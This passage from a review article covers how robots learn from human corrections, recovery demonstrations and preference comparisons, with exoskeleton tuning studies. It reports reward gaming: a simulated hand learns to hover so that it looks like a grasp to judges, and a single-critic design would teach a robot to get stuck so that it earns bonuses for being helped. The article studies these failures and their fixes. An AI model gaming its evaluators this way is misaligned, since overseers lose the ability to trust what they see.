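That freedom turned out to be important in the cable task, where the researchers also trained a version with a constant penalty for departing from a reference action learned from people. Both versions needed less and less help at first. After about 70 minutes, the version without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time and needed no interventions, while the version with it succeeded 45% of the time and was still under human control for 11.3% of steps. This comparison rests on one training run for each version, but it fits the evidence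 that people's corrections help a machine start learning but are a poor target for it to match.

### Q-OIL's two critics

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL around their findings about people. It gives the robot a small bonus for every step of human control, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions. If those actions don't help, the robot will eventually learn that from the task reward.

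A bonus like this can easily backfire. A critic learns the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next, so any reward spreads backwards to the actions that led to it. A bonus on a correction therefore also raises the value of the actions that made somebody step in.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and each step of human control earns a bonus of 0.1. A robot that can finish alone in ten steps should value doing so at 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it wastes one step and a person then takes over and finishes in ten, it collects ten bonuses as well as the reward. A single critic would assign the wasted step a value of 0.93, so the robot would learn to get stuck and wait for help.

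Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics:

task critic = task reward + discount × task critic's value of the next step

optimistic critic = task reward + bonus + discount × task critic's value of the next step

The policy follows the optimistic critic, but that critic estimates future rewards using the task critic, which is trained without bonuses. In the example, the wasted step is now worth 0.9 × 0.39, or 0.35, less than the 0.39 for finishing alone. The person's first action after the takeover is worth 0.39 + 0.1 = 0.49. The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's actions without rewarding the robot for getting into trouble. As the robot needs less help, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of its experience and their influence fades. Q-OIL also weakly encourages the robot to imitate the corrections.

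In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL performed best with the fewest interventions. The tasks on a real robot arm were putting a pen in a bowl, opening a shirt button and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10% to 50% higher than those of other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the real arm, so these results don't show how well Q-OIL works with different operators.

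The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained VLA that controlled two robot arms. They compared Q-OIL with and without the bonus to isolate the effect of the bonus, which is their main idea.

| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket: success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task: training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube: success | 30% | 70% |
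| Same task: training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both versions learned the first part of each task, such as picking up the bottle. They differed in the harder second part, where the robot had to stretch the pocket open or pour the beans. The success rates come from 30 attempts at the bottle task and only ten at the coffee task, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### What corrections add and what practice adds

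The robotics company Physical Intelligence had already combined corrections with practice on a larger scale. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) present a method called RECAP and use it to train a successor to π0.5, the VLA in the SAPS and Assistron studies. The robot attempts a task many times. In some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.

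The change in this prediction shows whether an action helped:

advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Each step has a reward of −1. If the robot is predicted to need 40 more steps and, ten steps later, 25 more, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5, so the robot has saved five steps. RECAP marks an action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with this mark as extra text in its input. When the robot is working, the input includes the positive mark so that the VLA produces positive actions.

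RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

Amin and colleagues use human corrections and the robot's own practice for different purposes. Corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find by itself. But a person who takes over from the robot disrupts the task, and even experts don't make corrections consistently. Corrections also do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed, which the robot improves through practice.

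Some of the experiments used no corrections. In one, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts each. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end it completed 50% more items per hour. In another, it learned to stop folding a shirt with the collar face down and reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts. People can therefore remove a specific fault from a policy that already succeeds fairly often just by judging its results.

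In the cardboard box assembly task, each round combined 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the corrections, because there was no matching run without them. HIL-SERL's results suggest that corrections matter most when a robot almost never succeeds by itself, because it then has almost no successes to learn from.

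RECAP also marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. Their operators may have been better than the eight people in the Q-OIL study, who worked with a restricted interface. With operators like those eight, RECAP would mark many poor corrections as positive, and the VLA would learn to produce clumsy movements when asked for good ones.

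## Do corrections teach a machine to recover from its errors?

Even a skilful correction may teach a robot only part of what it needs to recover by itself. Recovery takes four steps: the robot has to detect the error, return to a familiar state, resume the task, and avoid the same error next time. For example, if the fork misses the melon and slides towards the edge of the plate, the arm has to detect the miss, lift the fork back above the plate, try again, and aim better at the next meal.

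### What each kind of input teaches

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recoveries in only 3.68% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset. Corrections don't automatically add more. When operators in the paper's own experiment could correct the robot however they liked, they mostly continued the task from wherever the robot had ended up and seldom moved it back first.

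| Step | Human input that teaches it |
|---|---|
| Notice the deviation | The moment at which the operator takes over |
| Get back to a familiar state | The operator's movement away from the error |
| Resume the task | The rest of the correction, and ordinary demonstrations |
| Avoid the error next time | A comparison of the correction with the robot's own plan, or a judgement that the attempt failed |

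Hu and colleagues therefore gave operators two rules. The first was to move the robot back to a familiar position after taking over, before continuing with the current part of the task. The second was to end the attempt after that part, because the later parts would have started from situations the robot wouldn't have reached alone. A heat map on the operator's screen showed where the grippers had usually been during the demonstrations.

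Moving back requires less precision than doing the task, since many earlier positions will do, and each return gives the robot another try. If every try succeeds with probability p,

chance of success within n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 50% chance of success, a robot that gets three tries has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the tries are independent, but a robot that misjudges where the collar is may miss it for the same reason every time. After training on five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of attempts. An earlier system with a different robot reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues also did consistently better than HG-DAgger on their own robot, which is a fairer comparison.

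### Late corrections

An operator who takes over late has to undo the mistake before making progress. A policy that copies the whole correction also learns to undo, but it may not learn when to do so, because the camera images just before a good grasp and just after a failed one can look very similar. The robot may then back away from a banana it was about to pick up properly.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system that helps people step in sooner. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace and updates it twice a second. The operator, not the software, decides when to intervene, and takes over when the path leads somewhere wrong, such as towards the pot before the robot has picked up the carrot. The policy keeps planning while the operator is in control, and the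 operator lets go when the displayed plan looks right again.

The researchers compared these proactive corrections with reactive ones, for which the operator wore no headset and took over when an error happened or looked likely. They tested four tasks with three amounts of demonstration data each, and counted unnecessary recovery movements in ten successful attempts at each of the 12 settings. Policies trained with HG-DAgger on reactive corrections made 214 such movements, or 1.8 per attempt, while those trained on proactive corrections made 21. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases, so their quantity doesn't explain the difference. Deciding which movements were unnecessary took judgment, but borderline cases are unlikely to account for a tenfold gap.

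Fewer wasted movements did not reliably mean more successes. The table shows the average success rate over the four tasks with the smallest amount of demonstration data. Before any corrections, the average was 16%.

| Training method | Reactive | Proactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer the corrections to the robot's plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

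The second method trains the robot to avoid the error next time. It pairs each plan that the robot made during a takeover with what the arm did over the same 1.5 seconds, and trains the policy on these pairs with the noisy choice model. In place of a higher reward, the model uses a lower imitation loss, which means that the policy reproduces a movement more accurately. The method works well with proactive corrections, but with the mixed data it left the robot worse than it had been with no corrections. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that reactive corrections favour moving back in situations where proactive ones favour moving forward. Copying did best with the mixed data, which suggests that some recoveries are worth showing to the robot, as Hu and colleagues argue. Each result comes from only five episodes with corrections and 25 test attempts per task.

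### Detecting when and where to correct

The timing of human corrections can teach a robot to notice trouble by itself. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026), a robot ran a fixed policy while an operator nudged its arm with a handheld controller during eight to ten attempts at each task. A detector trained on the five time steps before each nudge fired in all ten later runs without a human, while one trained on moments during the nudges fired in none. During a nudge the person has already moved the arm, so the second detector learned to recognise positions that the robot seldom reaches alone.

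The successful detector fired in every run, but not always at the right moments. When the task was to insert a marker into a groove, it detected the start of only 17 of the 36 corrections in recordings held back from its training. It is also specific to the task, and to the operator because people differ in how soon they step in.

The nudges also contained information about where to search for a better movement. Each nudge changes the angles of seven joints, so it can be written as a list of seven numbers. Singh and colleagues computed

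M = average of (adjustment × adjustmentᵀ)

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the combinations of joint movements that people used most. Two combinations were enough for inserting a marker and for stacking cups, and three for stacking trays. They accounted for 96.0% to 97.7% of the squared size of the adjustments. The robot then practised by itself, using reinforcement learning to find which adjustments worked. It made adjustments only when the detector fired, and only with these combinations.

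This raised success from 12 to 27 of 36 attempts. A policy that copied the human adjustments succeeded in 11, no better than the robot without help. The copying policy could move all seven joints freely, which may explain part of the gap. But when Singh and colleagues restricted another copying policy to the same directions, its typical adjustments were still 3.7 times larger than those the robot had learned through practice. People's nudges were a good guide to when and in which direction to adjust, but a poor one to how far. This fits evidence from the Q-OIL study that people often steer badly during takeovers.

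### Handing control back

If the operator returns control too early, the robot may fail again at once, while waiting too long wastes time and records movements that the robot could already do. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the takeover and the return of control. The system stores what the cameras showed at each moment of the attempts in the training data, along with the next 40 actions. Five times a second, it looks up moments that resemble the present one and checks whether the scene is familiar and whether the policy's planned actions resemble those that worked before. If either check fails twice in a row, the operator gets control. The policy keeps planning in the background and gets control back when both checks pass twice in a row.

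While the policy is in control, the system searches only the part of its memory near the current stage of the task, because the same view can call for different actions at different stages. While the operator is in control, it searches the whole memory, since the operator may have completed part of the task. Tang and Zhi also set different thresholds for losing and regaining control, using successful demonstrations they had kept out of training. The policy loses control if its plan scores among the worst 5% on either check, and regains it only if the plan scores above the worst 30% on both. With a single threshold, a score fluctuating around it would switch control back and forth.

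On seven tasks with two robot arms, average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of corrections in which the system set when control switched between person and robot. When operators decided when to switch, success reached 68.6%, and they spent more time in control, 179.9 seconds per task compared with 122.9. Recording ten more full demonstrations took about 465 seconds per task and raised success only to 56.0%. Tang and Zhi think manual switching did worse because operators handed control back late, which diluted the training data with movements the policy could already perform. But their system also set when people took over, so the comparison can't separate the effect of takeover timing from that of hand-back timing.

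In a test of the switching, researchers moved a box five centimetres so that the robot missed its lid. The system switched control correctly in both directions in all ten runs, and raised no false alarms in ten undisturbed runs. Two older monitors interrupted 80% and 90% of the undisturbed runs. One of them, LazyDAgger, never returned control to the policy, because the policy's plans kept differing too much from what the operator was doing.

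In another test, they lowered an object in a way that barely changed its appearance, and the robot kept grasping at nothing. The system still called the operator every time, because its search moved forward through the stored attempts until it ran out of matching moments. Without this forward search, it called the operator only 30% of the time. A monitor that checks only whether a scene looks familiar can miss that a robot is stuck.

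### Clumsy takeovers of humanoids

In Tang and Zhi's set-up, the operator holds arms that move with the robot's, so their hands are already in the right position when they take over. Taking control of a humanoid by motion capture is harder because the operator first has to match its posture. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics company XPENG and three universities, reports that even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the robot's hand back before they make progress.

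The researchers divided each such attempt into the robot's own work, an adaptation phase while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and the recovery itself. Each time step costs one point, and a penalty of 500 points comes at the end of the adaptation phase, as if the attempt had failed there. A value function learns to predict the remaining score with the loss

loss = w × (target − prediction)²

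where w is τ if the target is above the prediction and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ above 0.5, predictions that are too low cost more than ones that are too high. The value function therefore leans towards the best recoveries seen from similar situations, and clumsy ones pull its estimate down less. The VLA then trains on labelled actions as in RECAP, but a human correction counts as good only if its advantage is among the highest 30%.

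Simply copying the human actions made the robot worse at erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster than it had been before the corrections. Over three rounds of practice and corrections, the *ROVE* method raised success from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. An otherwise identical version that moved the penalty to the moment of takeover succeeded 50% of the time, down from 65%. Each version had 20 attempts, so the difference is only three successes, and the placement of the penalty may matter less than it seems.

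Copying corrections can work well when they are clean. In *SimPT*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a scripted expert with full knowledge of the simulation to correct a vision-language-action model on seven tasks. Simply imitating the expert raised success from 67.3% to 82.1%, while RECAP reached 76.5%. So whether a machine should copy a takeover depends a good deal on how well the operator can control the robot.

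### Backing up or switching to another policy

A designer can also leave the task policy unchanged and add a separate method of recovery. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods on a benchmark of 2,000 simulated situations in which a robot has gone off course, for instance by losing its grip or reaching for the wrong object. The benchmark stores the sequence of actions that led to each situation and replays it before handing control to the policy under test, so every policy starts from the same situation. It includes only situations from which four reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of trials.

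Success from a normal start was a poor guide to recovery. A policy called UnifoLM completed 98.83% of tasks from the normal start and 48.00% from these situations, while π0.5 completed 94.17% and 64.40%. Part of the drop comes from leaving out the easy situations, but this doesn't readily explain why the two policies' ranking reversed.

The researchers then tried to help π0.5 in 200 test situations, with five trials of each. In one approach, the simulation went back 30 steps and π0.5 tried again. In the other, a correcting policy took control for 30 steps and then returned it. This policy had learned from other policies' successful recoveries in situations where π0.5 usually failed. Both approaches began either at the point human annotators had marked as the deviation or when a trained monitor first detected trouble.

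| Help for π0.5 | At the marked point | When the monitor detects trouble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| Back up 30 steps | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Correcting policy for 30 steps | 71.2% | 75.5% |

Backing up did slightly better, but in the simulation it restores the objects as well as the arm. A real robot can retrace its movements, but that won't stand a toppled cup upright or put spilled soup back in a bowl. The correcting policy has to deal with the scene as it is, so its result is probably the better guide to how real robots would perform.

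### Errors that nobody corrected

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also keeps recovery separate from the task, on real robots. A vision-language model monitors the camera feeds. When it detects a failure, it gives an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down" and starts a recovery policy if that policy has learned the instruction. The model then checks that the scene is usable before the task policy restarts. This should also limit unnecessary recoveries, since the recovery policy runs only when the model reports a failure. Adding recovery skills raised the average success rate across four tasks from 77.5% to 87.5%.

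If the robot has no suitable recovery, a person demonstrates one, and the robot can use it after the next round of training. While the robot learned to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. So the robot can apply what it learned when a known failure recurs. A new kind of failure can still require a person, although a coding agent worked out some recoveries beforehand in simulation. Liu and colleagues leave sharing recovery skills between tasks to future work.

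Li and colleagues' results suggest that such sharing won't be easy. One policy, LingBot-VA, recovered from bad positions 86.36% of the time when approaching an object but 21.74% of the time when placing one. Policies were also especially bad at recovering from their own mistakes. On one of the two simulation platforms, they recovered in 15% to 20% of trials that started from their own failures, while the best alternative policy recovered in 58% to 70% of those trials. Repeated tries therefore help less than they would if each try were independent, and a robot may need to learn a different movement.

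Researchers can train a robot on a wider range of errors without asking an operator to correct each one on the robot. *EgoRecovery* (2026) uses videos of people recovering from mistakes with their own hands to reduce the amount of robot data needed. But the robot still needs recovery data of its own to learn how to handle contact, grasp an object again or perform a new kind of recovery. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes methods that alter successful demonstrations in a learned simulation to produce failures paired with corrections, then filter out the physically implausible ones. These methods can cover errors that no operator has seen, if the simulation can produce them.

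None of the experiments with human corrections tested whether a robot corrected on one kind of error could recover from a different kind, so how far recovery generalises is largely unknown. Hu and colleagues found that policies which made more recovery movements also succeeded more often, but those policies came from later rounds and had more training of every sort. The trials are also short. The last round of the mahjong task had no takeovers in seven episodes, but there would be about a 6% chance of that even if people took over in a third of all episodes, so it doesn't show that the robot no longer needs an operator.

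## When does judging behaviour afterwards work better than steering it?

To correct a robot, an operator has to be watching, react in time and be able to steer it somewhere better. Someone comparing two recordings can replay them and answer a day later, without knowing how to do the task. Comparisons are therefore most useful for behaviour that nobody can perform or steer, provided that failed attempts do no harm and the judge can tell what makes one attempt better than another.

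### From answers to a reward function

Learning from comparisons is a loop. The machine acts, and the software takes short clips from the recordings. A person watches two clips and says which is better. The software fits a reward function to all the answers so far, and reinforcement learning trains the machine's policy to score highly on it. The policy then behaves differently, so the person gets new clips to compare.

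The reward function scores each moment, and a clip's score is the sum over its moments. The noisy choice model turns the scores of two clips into a predicted answer. Fitting the reward function means minimising

loss = −(sum over comparisons of log P(the clip the person chose))

which is lowest when the reward function gives a high probability to the answers people actually gave.

Suppose the reward function gives clip A a score of 1 and clip B a score of 2. With β = 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. The person chooses A anyway. The update raises the score of the chosen clip by

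step size × (1 − P(the clip the person chose))

and lowers the other score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.37 and B falls to 1.63, so the probability of A is now 0.43. If the person had chosen B, as predicted, each score would have moved by only 0.13.

The reward function is usually a neural network. The update changes the network's parameters, so it also raises the scores of other moments that resemble those in clip A. A few hundred answers can therefore produce scores for behaviour nobody has judged.

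### Backflips in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this loop could train neural networks on complex tasks. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then showed them pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them.

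On simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward function. At three to five seconds each, that is 35 to 58 minutes of work. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient compared with error-free answers calculated from the true reward. They did better than the error-free answers at making a four-legged robot walk, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers. In Q*bert, the policy never learned to pass the first level from human answers, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

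Those tasks already had reward functions, so the researchers could check the results. The backflip had no reward function, and a simulated robot learned it from 900 answers. Giving them took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. The researchers judged these clips themselves, so the experiments don't show how well someone unfamiliar with the system would have done.

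The timing of people's answers also mattered. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward function was based only on the behaviour of an untrained policy. The policy later moved into situations where the scores were wrong. In the game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. If people keep answering during training, they can mark such behaviour down when it appears.

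The clip length was a compromise, because longer clips gave the software more information per answer but took longer to watch. Single frames would have required many more comparisons, and with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. They also found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring each one.

### Comparisons on real robots

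Seventy hours of practice is easy to run in simulation but hard to run on a real arm. Pairs of trajectories that can be compared fairly are also hard to produce on a real robot. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier method, GRAPE, which trains a VLA to prefer successful trajectories to failed ones, and considers it infeasible in the real world because both trajectories must start under the same conditions. The paper uses human interventions instead, much like the methods that treat a correction as a comparison.

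Researchers are still looking for other ways to train VLAs on judgements of quality. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses ranked trajectories together with statements about how good they are. *JevVLA* (2026) trains a separate module alongside the VLA and handles the outcomes of attempts, corrected actions and demonstrations differently, because a verdict on a whole attempt covers a much longer stretch of time than a correction of one movement.

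In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a robot move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula, among other tasks. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. People find it hard to say which attempt is better overall, and their answers are inconsistent. The researchers therefore asked which was better on each of several qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and let people name the qualities themselves. The reward function takes the name of the quality as an input, so the noisy choice model can predict the answer for each quality separately.

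As in RECAP, the policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad. Its input includes each attempt's scores on the separate qualities, whereas RECAP gives each attempt a single positive or negative mark.

On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method on each task. Its advantage over ordinary comparisons was smaller in a simulated task of putting two objects into the right containers in the right order. Policies trained on separate qualities succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for those trained on overall comparisons, and the margins of error overlap. Methods that used only success labels reached 17% at best. When nearly every attempt fails, these labels contain almost no information, but a person can still say which failure came closer.

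The success rate also depends a good deal on how the policy uses the answers to the questions. Another version used the same reward function but averaged the scores into one number and trained the policy by a different method, and it succeeded in only 18% of attempts on the same task.

### Feeling which gait is better

Exoskeleton users judge by feel instead of watching clips. The method Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2019 could handle only one or two settings at a time. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended it to six: step length, duration, width and height, and two pelvis angles.

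Ten values for each setting would give a million possible gaits, so the software avoids calculating how much the user would like every one. It draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates highest, and picks the next gait from points on that line and gaits it already has feedback on. The user walks and says whether this gait is better than the last. They can also suggest a change, such as a shorter step, which the software records as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried.

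Six people who had never used an exoskeleton tried 30 gaits each in about an hour. The researchers then had them compare the gait the software rated best with four random ones, without telling them which was which. Four people preferred the top-rated gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. In total, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, where chance would give 12. But beating random gaits is a fairly easy test and doesn't show that the software found anyone's favourite. The participants also wanted different things. One person's choices fitted a measure of stability directly opposed to the one that best fitted several others' choices.

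Later systems tune exoskeletons that assist a person's own walking. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, 14 people made up to 50 choices to adjust four settings of an ankle exoskeleton. They preferred the result to random settings about nine times out of ten. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the assistance in real time as the wearer states preferences.

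In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons. A session took about 21 minutes, including the final tests. In those tests, participants preferred the tuned settings to random ones 90.7% of the time. There were only five participants, all already familiar with the exoskeleton. They chose the tuned settings less often when the random ones were similar, as the noisy choice model predicts.

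The best settings for slow walking may not suit fast walking, and repeating the procedure at every speed would be tiring. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, let the software use answers from one walking speed to estimate preferences at similar speeds. They tested the method on recorded data from an ankle exoskeleton. After five trials at each speed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.720 with estimates based on all the answers, compared with 0.644 when the software learned each speed separately. Separate learning would have needed about eight trials per speed to do as well. In simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly between conditions. Nobody has yet used the method to tune an exoskeleton while someone is wearing it.

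### Letting users turn the dial

Exoskeleton users can also adjust the settings themselves, which is closer to steering. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022) describes an experiment in which people walked with an ankle exoskeleton and adjusted it by touching points on a blank grid. One direction on the grid changed the strength of the assistance and the other its timing, but nobody told the participants this. People new to exoskeletons took about one minute and 45 seconds on average to settle on a preference. The later University of Michigan account adds that users could do this only after a couple of hours of finding out what felt comfortable, so the short time is a little misleading.

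| Study | Method | Settings | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | Comparisons and suggestions | 6 | 30 gaits | About 1 hour |
| University of Michigan, ankle | Comparisons | 4 | Up to 50 choices | As long as people liked |
| Liu and colleagues, hip | Comparisons | 6 | 20 choices | 21 minutes, with tests |
| University of Michigan, ankle | Touchscreen | 2 | Free exploration | 1 minute 45 seconds |
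| Schäfer and colleagues, hip | Thumbstick | 4 | Typically about 30 settings | 11 minutes |

Turning the dial looks faster, but the studies used different devices and numbers of settings, and none had the same people try both methods. Turning the dial also leaves the search to the user. In the thumbstick study, Schäfer and colleagues found that people changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored a timing in only one direction from where it started. Searching this way can miss good combinations. For example, a later push might feel wrong until the next swing of the leg also starts later. Software that chooses the pairs can change several settings at once and offer combinations the user wouldn't have tried.

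A dial therefore makes sense for two or three settings whose effects people feel immediately, but comparisons are more useful when there are many settings or the settings interact. Schäfer and colleagues recommend letting an algorithm guide the search while the user judges the results.

A dial is also easier to readjust when preferences change. In the touchscreen experiment, newcomers wanted more assistance as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than newcomers did. So a reward function fitted to someone's first hour in an exoskeleton may soon be out of date.

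### What a comparison can't do

A comparison can't stop a harmful act in progress. With an exoskeleton, the person has to walk with a bad gait before they can reject it, and *ROIAL* (2020) warns that exploring the full range of gaits may repeatedly expose users to ones that feel unsafe or uncomfortable.

Researchers limit the danger by restricting what the machine may try. Tucker and colleagues took their gaits from a library computed in advance, and Liu and colleagues kept every setting within a safe range fixed beforehand. Participants in the 2020 gait study could also start and stop each walk themselves, which is a corrective intervention, so the comparisons still depended on another feedback channel for safety. The backflip was performed in simulation, where a fall could not hurt anyone.

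Another limit of asking people which attempt is better is that their answers don't show what to change. If someone prefers one of two recordings of a robot setting a table, any of hundreds of moments could be the reason. Torne and colleagues give an example where a reward function trained on overall comparisons gave a large reward near the end of an attempt, although the robot had not just finished any part of the task. When the reward function was trained on people's judgements of separate qualities, it gave rewards at about the times the robot put down each plate, the cup and the cutlery.

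People can add the missing detail in other ways. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes systems that ask whether the user wants more or less of an attribute, such as speed. In others, the user watches one attempt and comments in ordinary language, for instance by asking for larger slices of a dessert. Learning from such comments took almost half as much time as learning from pairs, partly because the user watched only one recording instead of two.

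Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, collected finer judgements without using pairs at all. An expert gave every half-second of a robot's peeling a thickness category, then rated the whole peel for qualities such as smoothness. The robot learned small adjustments to its existing policy by imitating highly rated moments more strongly:

weight of a moment ∝ exp(β × rating)

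This improved performance by up to 40%, although each test had only five trials. One expert applied a fixed set of criteria throughout, which probably made the ratings more consistent than a crowd of contractors' would be.

These methods bring back part of the original problem, because people have to say what matters. Someone who knows only that a movement looks wrong may not be able to name a quality or suggest a change. But watching attempts seems to help people describe what matters. For the toast task, people used 41 labels. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, and considered wrinkles and alignment only once the folding was reliable.

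A judge can also only choose between things the machine has already done. If the robot drops the toast every time, the judge's choices can't show it how to hold the spatula. This matters less when the robot can keep practising, because the reward function also scores behaviour that nobody has compared. The simulated robot began with random movements, and people's choices led it step by step towards a backflip.

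Recombining old behaviour can help too. In one of Torne and colleagues' simulated tasks, the recordings showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. Their policy learned to put it on the right peg faster than in any recording of that movement, which policies trained on overall comparisons did not. But their policy already had examples of both the speed and the destination. In the HIL-SERL experiments, by contrast, a robot trained without corrections got nowhere near success and never learned to fit part of a car dashboard.

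### When appearances fool the judge

The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object exposed a different weakness. If a hand hovering in front of the object looks exactly like a real grasp from the camera's position, people will choose each about half the time, and the fitted reward function will give both the same score. Reinforcement learning is then likely to produce hovering, because it earns as much reward as grasping and is easier to learn.

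Collecting more answers doesn't correct a mistake that every judge makes for the same reason. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, tend to cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but more answers with the same mistake only increase confidence in the wrong reward function. Training also makes shared mistakes more common, because behaviour that looks better than it is earns a high score and the policy learns to repeat it.

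OpenAI solved the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A second camera at the side should also have worked, since it would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. But someone has to notice the trick before they can apply either fix.

Judges need to see enough of the attempt, and from a good angle. RL-VLM-F, an earlier system, uses a vision-language model to compare only the final frames of two attempts. A final frame can show that a plate is in the right place but not that the robot dropped it from a height. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model that compares whole videos instead.

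Replacing human judges with such models saves time but may preserve the judges' blind spots. *R2S-Eval* (2026) ranks policies using a vision-language model that describes each video in words, compares the descriptions and picks a winner. Its designers check these verdicts against human judgements, a sensible test of whether the model can stand in for a person. But if the people and the model see the same misleading view, they may agree and both be wrong.

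Specific questions might help judges notice details they would miss when forming an overall impression. A judge asked which robot held the object more securely may look for contact between the fingers and the object. Torne and colleagues designed their questions to make answers less ambiguous, and did not test whether the questions expose deceptive behaviour.

Checking the outcome is more reliable where it is possible. The software can have the robot lift its hand and measure whether the object rises with it, and a hovering hand will fail however convincing it looks. But somebody has to specify this check, and no similar check exists for the elegance of a backflip. A designer can use outcome checks for the parts of a task that can be specified and comparisons for the rest.

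What exoskeleton users feel can mislead them. According to Elliott Rouse, who worked on both Michigan studies, people are very insensitive to changes in how much energy they use. A comfortable setting might therefore save them no energy. Two groups checked this by measuring participants' breathing. Schäfer and colleagues found that people used 16.6% less energy walking with the settings they had chosen than when they wore the exoskeleton with its assistance off. Liu and colleagues report a reduction of 14.5% to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking, though only two or three people took part in those tests.

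## Which signal tells the machine most for each minute of human time?

A person can compare two options in a few seconds, but one comparison only slightly narrows down what they want. A demonstration takes longer to record but can reveal much more. Comparing the two methods requires a common measure of how much a machine learns from each.

### Options and trajectories

Jeon and colleagues extended the noisy choice model to nearly every kind of input, in a framework they call reward-rational choice. The table lists the options for four signals and the trajectory each option stands for.

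| Signal | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push, with the same start and end |
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Switching off | Press the switch or leave it | The path so far and then standing still, or the path as planned |

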